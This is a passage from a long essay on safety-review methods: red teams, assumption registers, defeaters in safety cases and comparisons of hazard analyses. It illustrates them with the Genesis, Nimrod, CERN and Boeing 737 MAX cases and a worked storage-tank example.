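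According to NASA slides on the accident, some project staff recognised that the new design departed from the old one but did not communicate this effectively. The project had planned a centrifuge test that would have checked the switches' direction, but replaced it with inspections of the drawings. The only record that managers heard about this change was a single bullet point at two reviews. According to Universe Today, the bullet point ended with "separate test not required". Another test confirmed that the switches worked but did not check which way they faced.

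A red team could have asked which test would fail if a switch were upside down, and would have found that none would. Reviewers can ask the same question about any safeguard. It is useful because it can reveal a missing check even when reviewers don't suspect the particular error.

The shared belief about heritage also explains why several layers of review gave so little protection. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of three reviews misses 30 per cent of serious errors. If they miss errors independently, all three will miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. Now suppose that one error in ten lies behind a belief that every reviewer holds, so that nobody finds it. If each review still misses 30 per cent overall, it must miss about 22 per cent of the other errors, and all three together miss:

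0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222³ = 0.11

That is 11 per cent, four times as many. A fourth review by people with the same belief would reduce it only to 10.2 per cent. But if one of the original three reviewers did not hold the belief, and found these errors as often as other errors, the figure would fall to 3.2 per cent.

The board's advice was consistent with this arithmetic. It judged that technical reviews had become "too superficial and perfunctory" and asked NASA to make them more effective rather than add more. It also wanted NASA to check inherited designs as thoroughly as new ones, and each project to have a plan for testing equipment as it would fly.

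### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, XV230, a British Nimrod MR2 military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that fuel had touched a very hot surface in a part of the aircraft that had no fire protection and that the crew could not reach.

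The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence's project team drew up the Nimrod aircraft's safety case, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *The Nimrod Review*). Haddon-Cave (2009), the barrister who led the inquiry, criticised all three organisations and ten individuals in *Nimrod Review*.

Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his judgment that the work became essentially a "tick-box" exercise that was full of errors and missed the key dangers. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* adds that the work took four years, so a lack of time can't be the whole explanation.

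The assumption that the system was "safe anyway" is harder to find than a false claim about a valve. It was a belief about why the safety case existed, not a step in the argument that a reviewer could look up and test, and it affected how hard people looked for every hazard. Someone who checked the entries one at a time could have found many mistakes without discovering what they had in common.

A long record of safe flights is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a fleet flies 10,000 hours a year for 30 years without a catastrophic fire. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, this is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 fires in 300,000 hours, or one every ten years at the same amount of flying. The record is even weaker evidence about parts that wear out or uses that have become more common. The Nimrod's own record also included earlier incidents that, according to Risktec, should have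 served as warnings.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. Like the Ariane board, he was judging in hindsight, so his evidence of carelessness is stronger than his claim about what careful people would have found. The Genesis red team's failure suggests that even experienced reviewers can miss a basic error when they trust an old design.

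After the review, the ministry accepted 80 of its 84 recommendations. In a statement that December, Haddon-Cave welcomed a new independent airworthiness authority, a new approach to safety cases and a new structure of duty holders, who are named people with personal responsibility for safe operation. These changes address who has authority over a safety case and who has to act on it, but they can't by themselves stop an independent authority from sharing the belief that an aircraft with a long record must be safe.

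### Confirmation bias in safety cases

Nimrod is central to a dispute about safety cases. Critics argue that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages them to collect supporting evidence and overlook the rest. They consider hazard analysis healthier because analysts look for ways the system could cause harm. Defenders reply that every approval rests on some argument for safety, and that writing it down lets other people challenge it.

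The Nimrod safety case supports both sides to some extent. The people who prepared it appear to have begun with the conclusion, as the critics would predict. But without a safety case they would probably have believed the same thing, and the inquiry would have had less written reasoning to examine. Haddon-Cave recommended a new approach to safety cases rather than abolishing them.

The experiments on dissent suggest that telling people to be critical helps somewhat, but that who those people are matters more. The Ministry of Defence is therefore right to tell projects to keep trying to refute their own safety arguments, but this is probably not enough if everyone doing it wants the project to go ahead.

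One response is to have the project team write the argument for safety and someone who gains nothing from approval write the strongest case against it. The person accepting the risk reads both before talking to either side. The project team answers each objection, which safety engineers call a defeater, in writing. No controlled trial appears to have compared this arrangement with an ordinary safety case.

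### Money, information and unfinished work

A reviewer who depends on the project for future contracts has a reason to be agreeable. Any loss from a missed risk may come years later or never, while an annoyed client can refuse to renew the contract next month. The project's customer or a regulator can reduce this pressure by choosing the reviewer, paying the fee and fixing the length of the appointment in advance. The Nimrod case shows that the title of independent adviser doesn't guarantee independence, though it doesn't show how much of the failure was due to money.

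Reviewers' dependence on the project for information is harder to remove, because only the project knows its system in detail. The Odyssey specialists had to rely on material from the organisations responsible for the spacecraft. The Genesis red team had a similar problem if its members learned about the switches from people who thought the design was old. Reviewers can protect themselves by choosing some of the evidence, for example by asking for a test's raw results instead of a slide about them, or interviewing a technician without a manager present.

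A project can also limit a review by asking a narrow question. A team asked only whether the calculations in the tank's fault tree are correct will rightly say yes, and the shared sensor will remain in the design. The final report should therefore state what the reviewers did not examine, in a place where the person accepting the risk will read it. Otherwise that person may treat a check of one component as approval of the whole system.

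Some findings are correct but nobody acts on them. Universe Today reports that the Genesis engineers knew they had to test the direction of the switches and decided to do so in a later phase, but they never did. In the Danish distillation unit, nobody acted on a dangerous valve fault because the action sheet was ambiguous. Each finding needs a named owner, a date and evidence that the work is complete, and the person who raised it is usually the best judge of that evidence.

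### Routine red teams

People who know that a red team visits every project at the same stage can prepare for it. They learn which questions it asks and write documents that answer them, while the red team learns which objections annoy senior managers. Artner and colleagues warn that structured techniques are unlikely to help if they become "box-checking exercises", and according to the book extract in Business Standard, insincere dissent will turn into "a mere formality". The boards that investigated Nimrod and Genesis both described reviews that had become formalities.

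But practice can also help. In the 1989 experiment, Schweiger and colleagues found that as managers gained experience with the methods, they made better decisions, re-examined their assumptions more, worked faster and reacted more favourably to the process. The laboratory exercise had none of the career pressure that builds up over years in a company, but the findings are still a reason to use red teams regularly while changing their members and questions.

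An organisation can check whether its red team has become a formality by tracking how often the team finds something important. If a competent team has a 30 per cent chance of doing so in each review, the chance of ten reviews in a row finding nothing is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. After a long series of clean reports, the organisation should therefore examine the red team, even though the projects may be sound.

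A manager could test the team more directly by planting flaws in a copy of the review documents, such as a safeguard that depends on the device it is meant to back up. If the team finds six of ten planted flaws, its success rate for flaws of that type is probably between 26 and 88 per cent. The range is wide, but a team that found none would clearly have a problem. The test is a weaker measure of how well the team finds assumptions that nobody has noticed, because the manager can plant only flaws that somebody has already thought of.

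## Assumption registers and recorded doubts

A red team disbands after its review, but an assumption that was true at the time may become false years later. An assumption register helps an organisation notice the change. Strategic planners, risk analysts and safety-case writers have each developed their own way of recording assumptions.

### Assumption-based planning

James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning around 1990 to help the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army's planners had been projecting current trends into the future, which made little sense as the Soviet bloc collapsed. Dewar's team started with an existing plan and looked for the assumptions behind it. Their 1993 report for RAND describes five steps:

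1. The planners identify the important assumptions, meaning those that would force a significant change of plan if they proved false. Dewar later called these load-bearing.
2. They pick out the vulnerable ones, which some plausible event could overturn within the period they are planning for.
3. They choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption weakening.
4. They plan shaping actions, which usually make an assumption more likely to hold.
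5. They plan hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

Dewar's 2002 book for RAND explains shaping and hedging actions with the example of a dinner date and an unreliable car. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action. For the storage tank, a separate sensor for the trip would be a shaping action. A wall around the tank would be a hedging action, and it would contain the spill whatever caused the overfill.

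The test of importance covers only assumptions whose failure would change an organization's plans. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces and had spent heavily to prepare for this. But fighting alone on some occasion would not have changed its plans, so Dewar's team did not count the assumption as important. They did count the assumption that the Army's long-range weapons would be effective, because the Army's proposed doctrine made little sense otherwise.

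Safety reviewers need to change the second step before they can use it. Dewar's team defined assumptions as statements about the future, so they looked for events that might overturn them. But a safety premise may already be false when someone writes it down. The tank's controller and trip, for example, have shared a sensor since a contractor connected them, so the premise that they are independent is already false. Reviewers need to check both whether a premise is true today and what could make it false later. The Ariane 5 reviewers needed to check for later changes because the assumption about horizontal bias had been true on Ariane 4.

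### Finding what a plan does not state

Organisations rarely list all their important assumptions, so Dewar's team had to infer many of them. They started with statements about what the Army would do and asked what would have to be true for each to be a sensible choice. "We will stress offensive operations" is a useful statement because an army could reasonably stress defence instead, while "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is much less useful because no army would aim to produce bad ones.

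The team also looked for missing alternatives. The doctrine depended on long-range weapons but did not discuss what to do if they were ineffective, which suggested that its writers assumed they would work. Such inferences are often controversial, so the team supported this one with evidence from interviews and earlier studies.

A safety reviewer can infer unstated assumptions from a design's safeguards. For example, a designer who fits one trip and no containment wall must believe that the trip will work when level control fails. The reviewer can then ask why the designer believes this, even if no document mentions it.

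Dewar's book adds three other places to look:

- Outsiders may notice a gap in the planners' list. He suggests presenting it as all the load-bearing assumptions "we could think of", which encourages a newcomer to add one. He says that some of the most critical hidden assumptions come to light this way.
- A plan can create new assumptions. A company that adopts a novel manufacturing process to keep up with a competitor may now depend on punctual equipment deliveries and stable interest rates.
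- An old assumption may have disappeared into routine. People once stated it openly, but it became part of standard procedure and nobody thinks to question it.

Dewar's team and the people who wrote the Army's doctrine agreed on a list of 23 assumptions behind it, 15 explicit and eight implicit. RAND published nine as examples, and the team later thought that only the implicit ones among those nine were arguably important. The same people had found and rated the assumptions, so they may have overrated the implicit ones. Still, the result suggests that a register copied from a document's "assumptions" page could omit the most important entries.

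The list can also become too long to use. The 1993 report calls 2,000 assumptions "clearly too many" and advises planners to shorten a list only with their leaders' involvement or explicit authority. That advice makes sense for safety reviews too, because whoever deletes an entry is deciding that nobody needs to check it.

### Registers in risk assessment

A quantitative risk assessment expresses risk in numbers, such as overfills per year. Analysts often keep an assumption register alongside the calculations and note where they used each assumption. A bare list is of little use to the person accepting the risk, because trivial and dangerous assumptions look the same in it.

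The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven proposed treating the possibility that an assumption is wrong as a risk, which he called assumption deviation risk. Analysts judge how far reality could depart from the assumption, how likely that is, what the consequences would be, and how good their knowledge is. Berner and Flage used similar judgements to decide which assumptions need the most attention, and Khorsandi and Aven developed a semi-quantitative way to include such judgements in a risk assessment.

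Thinking in terms of deviations helps because many assumptions can be partly wrong. If 1 per cent of the tank's control failures also disable the trip, the overfill rate is about 0.002 a year. At 5 per cent it is about 0.006, and at 20 per cent about 0.021. If the company accepts at most 0.005 overfills a year, the tank is safe enough as long as no more than about 4 per cent of control failures also disable the trip. An entry that gives this margin is more useful than one that records only "trip is independent", because an engineer can judge whether 4 per cent is plausible.

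The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes a related approach in NUREG-1855, its guidance on uncertainty in reactor risk assessments. Analysts concentrate on key assumptions, the ones they make where knowledge is incomplete and another reasonable choice could change the decision. They repeat the calculation with the alternatives to see whether the result still meets the commission's criteria. This keeps them from spending equal effort on every entry, but they can try an alternative only if they realise they made a choice. The guidance deals separately with uncertainty about what the model leaves out.

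Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, applied Dewar's idea of signposts to accidents. Companies often monitor general safety figures, such as the number of minor injuries, but a low injury rate is no evidence that the tank's trip has its own sensor. Leveson proposed deriving leading indicators from the assumptions in the hazard analysis, so that each shows, before an accident, that a particular assumption is weakening.

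### A register entry for the tank

A full entry for the premise about the tank might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Premise | The high-level trip is independent of level control. |
| Where analysts use it | In the fault tree, at the AND gate joining "level control fails" and "trip fails" |
| Effect if false | The overfill rate rises from 0.001 to 0.0208 a year if a fifth of control failures come from a shared sensor. The premise is load-bearing. |
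| Grounds | The instrument drawing. Nobody has inspected the wiring. |
| Chance that it is false | 5 per cent, the instrument engineer's estimate from similar tanks |
| Test | Hold the control sensor at a normal reading, raise the level under supervision and see whether the trip stops the flow. |
| Signposts | Both level readings freeze together; someone changes a sensor, its wiring or the control software; an inspector finds that the drawing is wrong. |
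| Shaping action | Give the trip its own sensor, cable and power supply. |
| Hedging action | Build a wall that can hold the tank's contents. |
| Owner | The site's instrument engineer, by name |
| Next review | In 12 months, or as soon as anyone sees a signpost |
| Status | Untested |

The entry contains the numbers needed for a formula that Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg published in 2010, in a paper on very unlikely catastrophes. They pointed out that a calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory could be wrong, the model could leave something out, or someone could have made a mistake in the arithmetic. If X is the accident and A means that the argument is sound, then:

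P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". If we treat the tank's small annual rates as probabilities, the 5 per cent chance of a shared sensor raises the estimate from 0.001 to about 0.002, the same correction as before. The formula also shows that if the chance of a shared sensor is above about 4.6 per cent, the analyst's possible error about the wiring contributes more to the estimate than the calculated risk does.

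Managers can use this to judge what a check is worth. Suppose they can either buy a trip that is ten times as reliable or have a technician trace the cable and fix any shared sensor. The better trip lowers the estimate to 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.02008, or about 0.0011. Tracing the cable lowers it to 0.001, so a day's inspection reduces the estimate slightly more than the new equipment does.

Small doubts also add up across a register. If a conclusion depends on 20 independent assumptions and each is 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. A manager who reads the entries one at a time could find each one reassuring and still face an 18 per cent chance that at least one is false.

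The formula cannot make up for missing knowledge. The tank calculation needs an estimate of how often the tank would overfill with a shared sensor, and reviewers can make that estimate only because somebody has thought of a shared sensor. For an assumption that nobody has noticed, P(X|not A) is a guess. Reviewers can still use a rough figure for the share of similar analyses that turned out to be seriously wrong, but they can't use it to work out what to inspect.

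Good signposts appear well before the accident. "No overfills so far" is a poor one for the tank, because even with the shared sensor, the chance of five years without an overfill is about 90 per cent. Five such years should lower the engineer's 5 per cent estimate only to about 4.5 per cent. The test in the entry could nearly settle the question in an afternoon.

Technicians sometimes check a trip by feeding an artificial high-level signal into its electronics. The tank's trip would pass this check because the signal enters after the shared sensor. Someone could then change the status to "tested" even though the premise was false.

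### Defeaters in a safety case

A safety case can include doubts as well as assumptions. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small drone whose battery is supposed to have enough charge to complete the flight. The doubt, called a defeater, is "Unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated".

The software company BlackBerry QNX encourages engineers to look for three types of doubt. In the tank's safety case, suppose the claim is that the trip will prevent an overfill when level control fails, and the evidence is a successful test:

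- A rebutting doubt is that the claim is false, because one sensor feeds both devices.
- An undermining doubt is that the evidence is wrong, perhaps because the technician recorded the result for a different tank.
- An undercutting doubt is that the evidence may be correct but does not support the claim, because the technician bypassed the sensor.

An undercutting doubt is easy to miss because a reviewer who checks the claim and the test record separately may find nothing wrong with either.

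Lists of common errors can help with the search. Gohar and colleagues reviewed ten papers containing six safety arguments and sorted the defeaters into seven broad categories. Some defeaters are logical, such as inferring that a drone can fly for eight minutes from two flights of one minute. Others concern the setting, such as stronger wind than expected. Still others concern the evidence, such as tests that did not include turbulence. Gohar and colleagues also warn against assuming that a battery is healthy because it has never had a fault, much like the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". They acknowledge that a list drawn from past arguments is likely to overlook new kinds of error.

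Some engineers organise the whole case around doubts, a method called eliminative argumentation. They try to refute every reason why the main claim could be false, as *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes. BlackBerry QNX sees this as a good use of confirmation bias, because engineers who have to argue that a system is unsafe will look for evidence that it is. However, Charlan Nemeth's experiments on assigned dissent give reason to expect less from designers who argue against their own work. The method also cannot address reasons that nobody has listed.

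The team then has to decide how to handle each defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), written for AI developers but based on general safety-case practice, describes the options. If the team refutes the defeater, they can drop it from the assessment. If they sustain it, they have to change the argument or the system. They can also accept it as a residual doubt. The case is incomplete until the team has dealt with every defeater, so they should decide which to tackle first.

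Accepting a residual doubt can be reasonable, but it is also the easiest way to close a difficult item. The person who accepts the system's risk should therefore approve each decision to accept a doubt, and the team should enter the doubt in the register with an owner and a signpost.

### Defeater Cards

Teams often record defeaters too briefly for anyone else to use. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, found some in the literature that amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for good records and designed a standard card. Besides an identifier, version, date and status, each card has six parts:

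| Part | What the team records |
|---|---|
| What | The claim or evidence in doubt, the defeater and how someone found it |
| Why | The reasons for taking it seriously, the assumptions behind it and its severity |
| Who | The people or software involved and their expertise |
| When | The trigger, the frequency and the stage of the system's life |
| Where | The component and the operating conditions |
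| How | Monitoring, remedies, evidence that the remedies work, their limitations and the remaining risk |

One sample card concerns a drone that combines radar, optical and radio data to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument relied on several sensors being more reliable than one. But when the sensors were badly calibrated, combining their data amplified the errors they shared, which is a more complicated form of the tank's problem.

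The sample also shows how a reviewer can use the detail on a card, which a one-line defeater would lack, to question the defeater itself. One field gives the problem's frequency as 15 per cent of 100 test missions, while another refers to delayed evasive manoeuvres in two of eight test flights. These may be different sets of flights, or the delays may be only one result of the problem, but the card includes no explanation.

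Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems, the drone and a molecular program, and published twelve more cards as examples. They leave user studies for later, so it isn't known whether teams resolve defeaters better with cards. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many minor doubts and omits serious ones to make the argument look robust. A long list of closed cards is therefore poor evidence of safety unless someone independent checks for missing doubts.

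### Counting defeaters at CERN

Companies seldom publish safety cases, so few counts exist of the defeaters in real ones. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) count the defeaters in a safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva. A stray beam could badly damage the machine, so a protection system monitors it and safely extracts the particles when something goes wrong.

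Three engineers from the consultancy Critical Systems Labs and a doctoral student used eliminative argumentation to write a safety argument for this system from twelve public documents. The work took 91.9 working days and produced 506 entries, of which 105 were defeaters and only one was an assumption. The method turns many assumptions into defeaters, which are doubts that someone has to answer. For example, "the energy setting is correct" becomes "unless the energy setting is incorrect".

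Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the argument and the list of defeaters. They confirmed all 102 that the team had classed as relevant. The public documents did not detail ten of these. Seven of the ten were residual risks, and three involved situations that the documents had not explored.

The experts also identified six relevant doubts that the team had missed or misclassified. They reclassified two defeaters that the team had called irrelevant, turned three of the team's claims into defeaters and added one new defeater. Viger and colleagues calculate two measures from these counts. Precision is the share of the supposedly relevant defeaters that really were relevant, which was 102/102, or 100 per cent. Recall is the share of all known relevant defeaters that the team had found:

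102 / (102 + 6) = 0.94

The recall figure probably overstates completeness, because it is based only on the omissions that three people noticed while reading a finished argument. Like the comparison of the two contractors' hazard lists, it excludes anything that everybody missed.

CERN may already have known about even the ten defeaters missing from the public documents, because its engineers also have internal documents and their own experience. Viger and colleagues had a further advantage because their firm had audited parts of the protection system between 2009 and 2012. They also have a commercial interest in the result because the firm prepares safety arguments for clients.

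The team calls the cost negligible beside the ten years and billions of dollars CERN spent building the collider, but that is the wrong comparison for a manager deciding how to spend 92 days on review. The team found one defeater for about every seven hours of work, including the time it spent learning the system and writing a full argument. In a fair test, another team would use a different method with the same documents and the same 92 days.

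The team also used the argument to propose performance indicators for the protection system. CERN replied that it already tracked the corresponding measurements, so the proposed indicators were sensible but added nothing new on this well-run machine.

### Boeing's assumptions about pilots

Writing down an assumption does not test it, as the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents show. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

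Boeing had added MCAS because the 737 MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up at steep angles. A sensor on each side of the aircraft measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If either sensor gave a high enough reading, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

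The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), examined how Boeing had assessed the risk that MCAS would activate by mistake. Boeing told the NTSB that it had used four assumptions:

- Pilots can readily recognise the problem and counteract it with normal movements of the controls, without a special procedure.
- They do not need exceptional skill or strength.
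- They act immediately to reduce the force on the controls.
- They follow the emergency procedures that they have learned by heart.

These assumptions were consistent with US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for flight controls on all its models. They were load-bearing because Boeing relied on them to rate a mistaken activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the equipment requirements were.

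Boeing also ran simulator tests in which it moved the tail at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would have used. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the control column and saw the nose drop. But Boeing caused the movement directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor, because it wanted to study how the pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause.

On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake and triggered warnings that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. None of this happened in the simulator tests. Like a test that feeds an artificial signal into the tank's trip, Boeing's tests bypassed the component that failed. They could support the premise that pilots can handle unwanted tail movement when nothing else is wrong, but the hazard rating depended on pilots handling it during several alarms.

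Three crews faced the failure in service and responded differently. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the captain eventually used the cutout switches that disconnect electric trim, and the crew continued with manual trim. The next crew, on flight 610, countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes before they lost control. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches but still had to pull on the column to hold the aircraft level. Judging by the flight data, the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then acted again.

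The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots. It relied on preliminary accident reports, and its chairman stressed in the announcement that the agency was not analysing the pilots' actions. The findings show that the tests left out an important condition, but they do not prove that a full simulation would have led Boeing to choose a different rating.

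These assumptions could have looked well supported in a register, where the owner could have written "FAA guidance" under grounds and "simulator test" under evidence. But the guidance only told manufacturers to assume that the pilot would take immediate action. Dewar's team calls this a directed assumption, one that a higher authority tells planners to make. A register should therefore have separate fields for who permits an assumption, what evidence supports it, and what conditions the test left out.

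There had been warnings about the guidance. A joint study by the FAA and industry reported in 2002 that no method was available to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design. After an Air France Airbus crashed in 2009, French investigators found that a series of failure messages had kept the crew from quickly diagnosing the problem. Either finding could have served as a signpost for an assumption that crews would diagnose problems quickly, if someone at Boeing or the FAA had been responsible for acting on it.

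### Rule changes after the accidents

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to account for every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond immediately and correctly. It also wanted the FAA to develop and require methods for validating such assumptions, and to reconsider the assumptions that its guidance allows. Finally, it recommended that the FAA alert foreign regulators, and set and enforce standards for cockpit systems that help pilots identify the most urgent problem.

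A law Congress passed in 2020 to reform aircraft certification requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, the agency now delegates fewer responsibilities to manufacturers and is expanding its evaluation of their assumptions about human behaviour, including pilot response times. The manufacturers' association GAMA (2023) included assumptions about flight crews, pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots among its topics for reform.

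*System Safety Assessments* (2024), a broader FAA rule, took effect in September 2024. It responds to a 2014 NTSB recommendation, made before the accidents, that FAA engineers receive guidance and training to ensure that manufacturers fully identify and justify their assumptions about new technology. The FAA put this guidance in an advisory circular that accompanies the rule. The rule lists four NTSB recommendations that it addresses, none of which is among the seven from 2019.

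The rule does turn one common assumption into a duty. A latent failure is one that nobody detects when it happens, such as a dead back-up that no one has needed yet. Manufacturers often relied on inspections to find these failures, but no regulation required those inspections. The 2024 rule requires manufacturers to include the necessary maintenance tasks in the aircraft's official airworthiness limitations, and to limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight. Dewar would call these shaping actions, because they make the assumption more likely to hold.

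Work on pilot response took longer. The aviation journalist Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA aimed to have revised guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025, along with a process to ensure that its engineers know when a manufacturer changes a safety assessment. Such changes mattered in the case of MCAS, which Boeing revised in March 2016. Boeing had pilots re-evaluate the hazards in a simulator and left the rating unchanged.

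### Evidence that registers help

Dewar's team acknowledged in its 1993 report that nothing done in the short term can prove the value of a planning method. Following one plan for years would not prove it either, unless a competing plan ran in parallel. The team instead judged its method by whether planners found it useful, which is weaker than any of the four levels of evidence.

Dewar's book gives some better evidence from individual cases. He reports that a typical application finds at least one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In one case, his team pointed out that a proposed military doctrine assumed the US would keep its lead in long-range weapons, and its writers changed the doctrine to address this. That case is evidence at the third level, a changed decision, but it comes from the method's developer and involves military planning rather than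 safety.

Another case had a less useful result. In late 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to assume continued economic growth. He agreed that it should consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had properly done so. Dewar still credits the method because the company was not entirely surprised. In a safety review, however, people can still die if an assumption is identified but not acted on, as happened with Challenger's booster seals.

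The CERN study provides evidence at the second level, because experts confirmed that the doubts were relevant. The changes that followed their review were to the written argument. None of these works compares accidents in projects that kept a register with accidents in similar projects that did not.

A company can check whether people use its register. An auditor could take the last 20 modifications to a plant and count how often someone reopened an affected entry before the work began. The auditor could also pick ten entries marked "tested" and compare the conditions of each test with those the safety conclusion requires. Neither check measures accidents prevented, but the second could expose a test like Boeing's, in which pilots faced the tail movement without the other alarms.

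## Whether the methods find different things

A pre-mortem, a red team or an assumption register is worth adding to a safety review only if it finds something that the same hours of ordinary hazard analysis would miss. No published study seems to have tested this by comparing any of the three with a fault tree or a HAZOP on the same system. Studies that compare hazard analysis methods with one another show how hard it is to separate the effect of a method from the effect of the people using it.

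### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a chemical company wants to know whether a pre-mortem adds anything to a HAZOP. A fair test would meet six conditions:

1. All the teams analyse the same system, with the same drawings, procedures and access to staff.
2. They spend the same number of person-hours, including preparation.
3. They work independently, and more than one team uses each method.
4. Someone who doesn't know which team wrote which list matches the findings, using rules fixed in advance.
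5. Independent experts rate the severity of each finding.
6. The researchers check the lists against what later went wrong, either by waiting or by choosing an old design whose failures the teams don't know about.

The company needs several teams per method because two teams using the same method also produce different lists. Suppose two HAZOP teams have 40 per cent of their combined list in common. If a HAZOP team and a pre-mortem team also have 40 per cent in common, the pre-mortem has added no more than a second HAZOP would have. If they have only 10 per cent in common, the methods probably find different things. The findings also need severity ratings, because the pre-mortem's additions could be trivial or concern the budget rather than safety.

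Gallop's torpedo experiment met several of these conditions, including the use of a historical plan with known failures, but it compared the pre-mortem with brainstorming. None of the published comparisons of hazard analyses described below meets all six conditions.

### Different methods or different analysts

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compares the two methods on a car's collision-avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes automatically if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher analysed the system with STPA. A second, who had not seen the results, then used FMEA with the same description of the system. The researchers later estimated that the two analyses had taken about the same time.

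The STPA produced 22 hazards and the FMEA 21. Sulaman and colleagues count 13 hazards on both lists, nine only on the STPA list and eight only on the FMEA list. Their detailed comparison, however, leaves 11 STPA hazards without a match. The counts differ because two of the matched STPA hazards each correspond to two narrower FMEA entries. Of the 30 distinct hazards in the detailed comparison, the STPA analyst found 22 and the FMEA analyst 19. The STPA analyst did the first round of matching, and the FMEA analyst then added a match that the STPA analyst had missed. Because the lists are short, a few such matching decisions can change the result.

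Some of the differences were important. Only the STPA analyst listed the three hazards in which a false signal makes the car brake unnecessarily, and only the FMEA analyst listed the two failures in switching between automatic and manual braking. The FMEA analyst scored each hazard from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the three numbers. The two switching failures each scored 80 out of 125, the joint highest on the list.

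Neither list includes a hazard caused by human error. The researchers suggest this is because the system involves little human input. But according to their description, a driver who steps in during automatic braking deactivates the system for that emergency. A driver who brakes too gently might therefore switch it off just before a collision. The design seems to assume that anyone who brakes will brake hard enough, and neither analyst wrote that assumption down.

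It isn't clear that the methods caused the differences between the lists. The two analysts had 11 of 30 hazards in common, or 37 per cent. The two British defence contractors, who both used HAZOP and checklists, had 39 per cent in common halfway through their work and 76 per cent at the end. So two people using different methods agreed about as much as two teams halfway through using the same methods, although the contractors' designs also differed. Experience may also explain the differences, since the FMEA analyst had 20 years in industry and the STPA analyst about five years in research. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods complemented each other, but a second STPA analyst might have added as much to the first one's list as the FMEA analyst did.

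An experiment by Stålhane and Sindre (2007), which Sulaman and colleagues summarise, gives a better reason to think that the choice of method affects where reviewers look. It compared FMEA with misuse cases, which describe how people could use a system in harmful ways. When the requirements were written as descriptions of how people would use the system, misuse cases were better for failures involving users, and FMEA was better for failures in the system's inner workings.

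### The claim that STPA finds everything

Leveson and Thomas make a much stronger claim for STPA, that in every evaluation against older methods such as fault trees, FMECA and HAZOP, it found all the causal scenarios they found and many others, at much lower cost. They support this with a footnote citing presentations at MIT workshops. They also mention cases in which the analysts did not know about a past accident and only STPA found its cause. This is the right kind of test, but readers can't judge the results without knowing which systems the analysts studied and how many times STPA missed the cause.

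One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every evaluation, and the collision-avoidance study, published three months before the handbook, appears to be one. A more experienced analyst using STPA might have found the brake-switching failures, but the claim is about what analysts have found rather than what they could find.

Evidence from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland supports the claim more strongly. In *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Koivisto (2025) used STPA on a back-up system that adds water to the spent fuel pool if normal cooling fails. The plant's existing risk model listed 40 ways the system's 27 components could fail, taken from an FMEA, and four operator errors, taken from a separate human reliability analysis. STPA identified all of them.

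STPA also gave more detail about the operators. The existing model uses a single probability that an operator either doesn't recognise the need for the system or fails to operate it. In one of the STPA scenarios, an operator follows the wrong procedure and connects the pump to an empty tank. In another, the operator makes the right connection but there is air in the water line. During a severe accident, nobody can reach the valve that would release the air, so the pump breaks.

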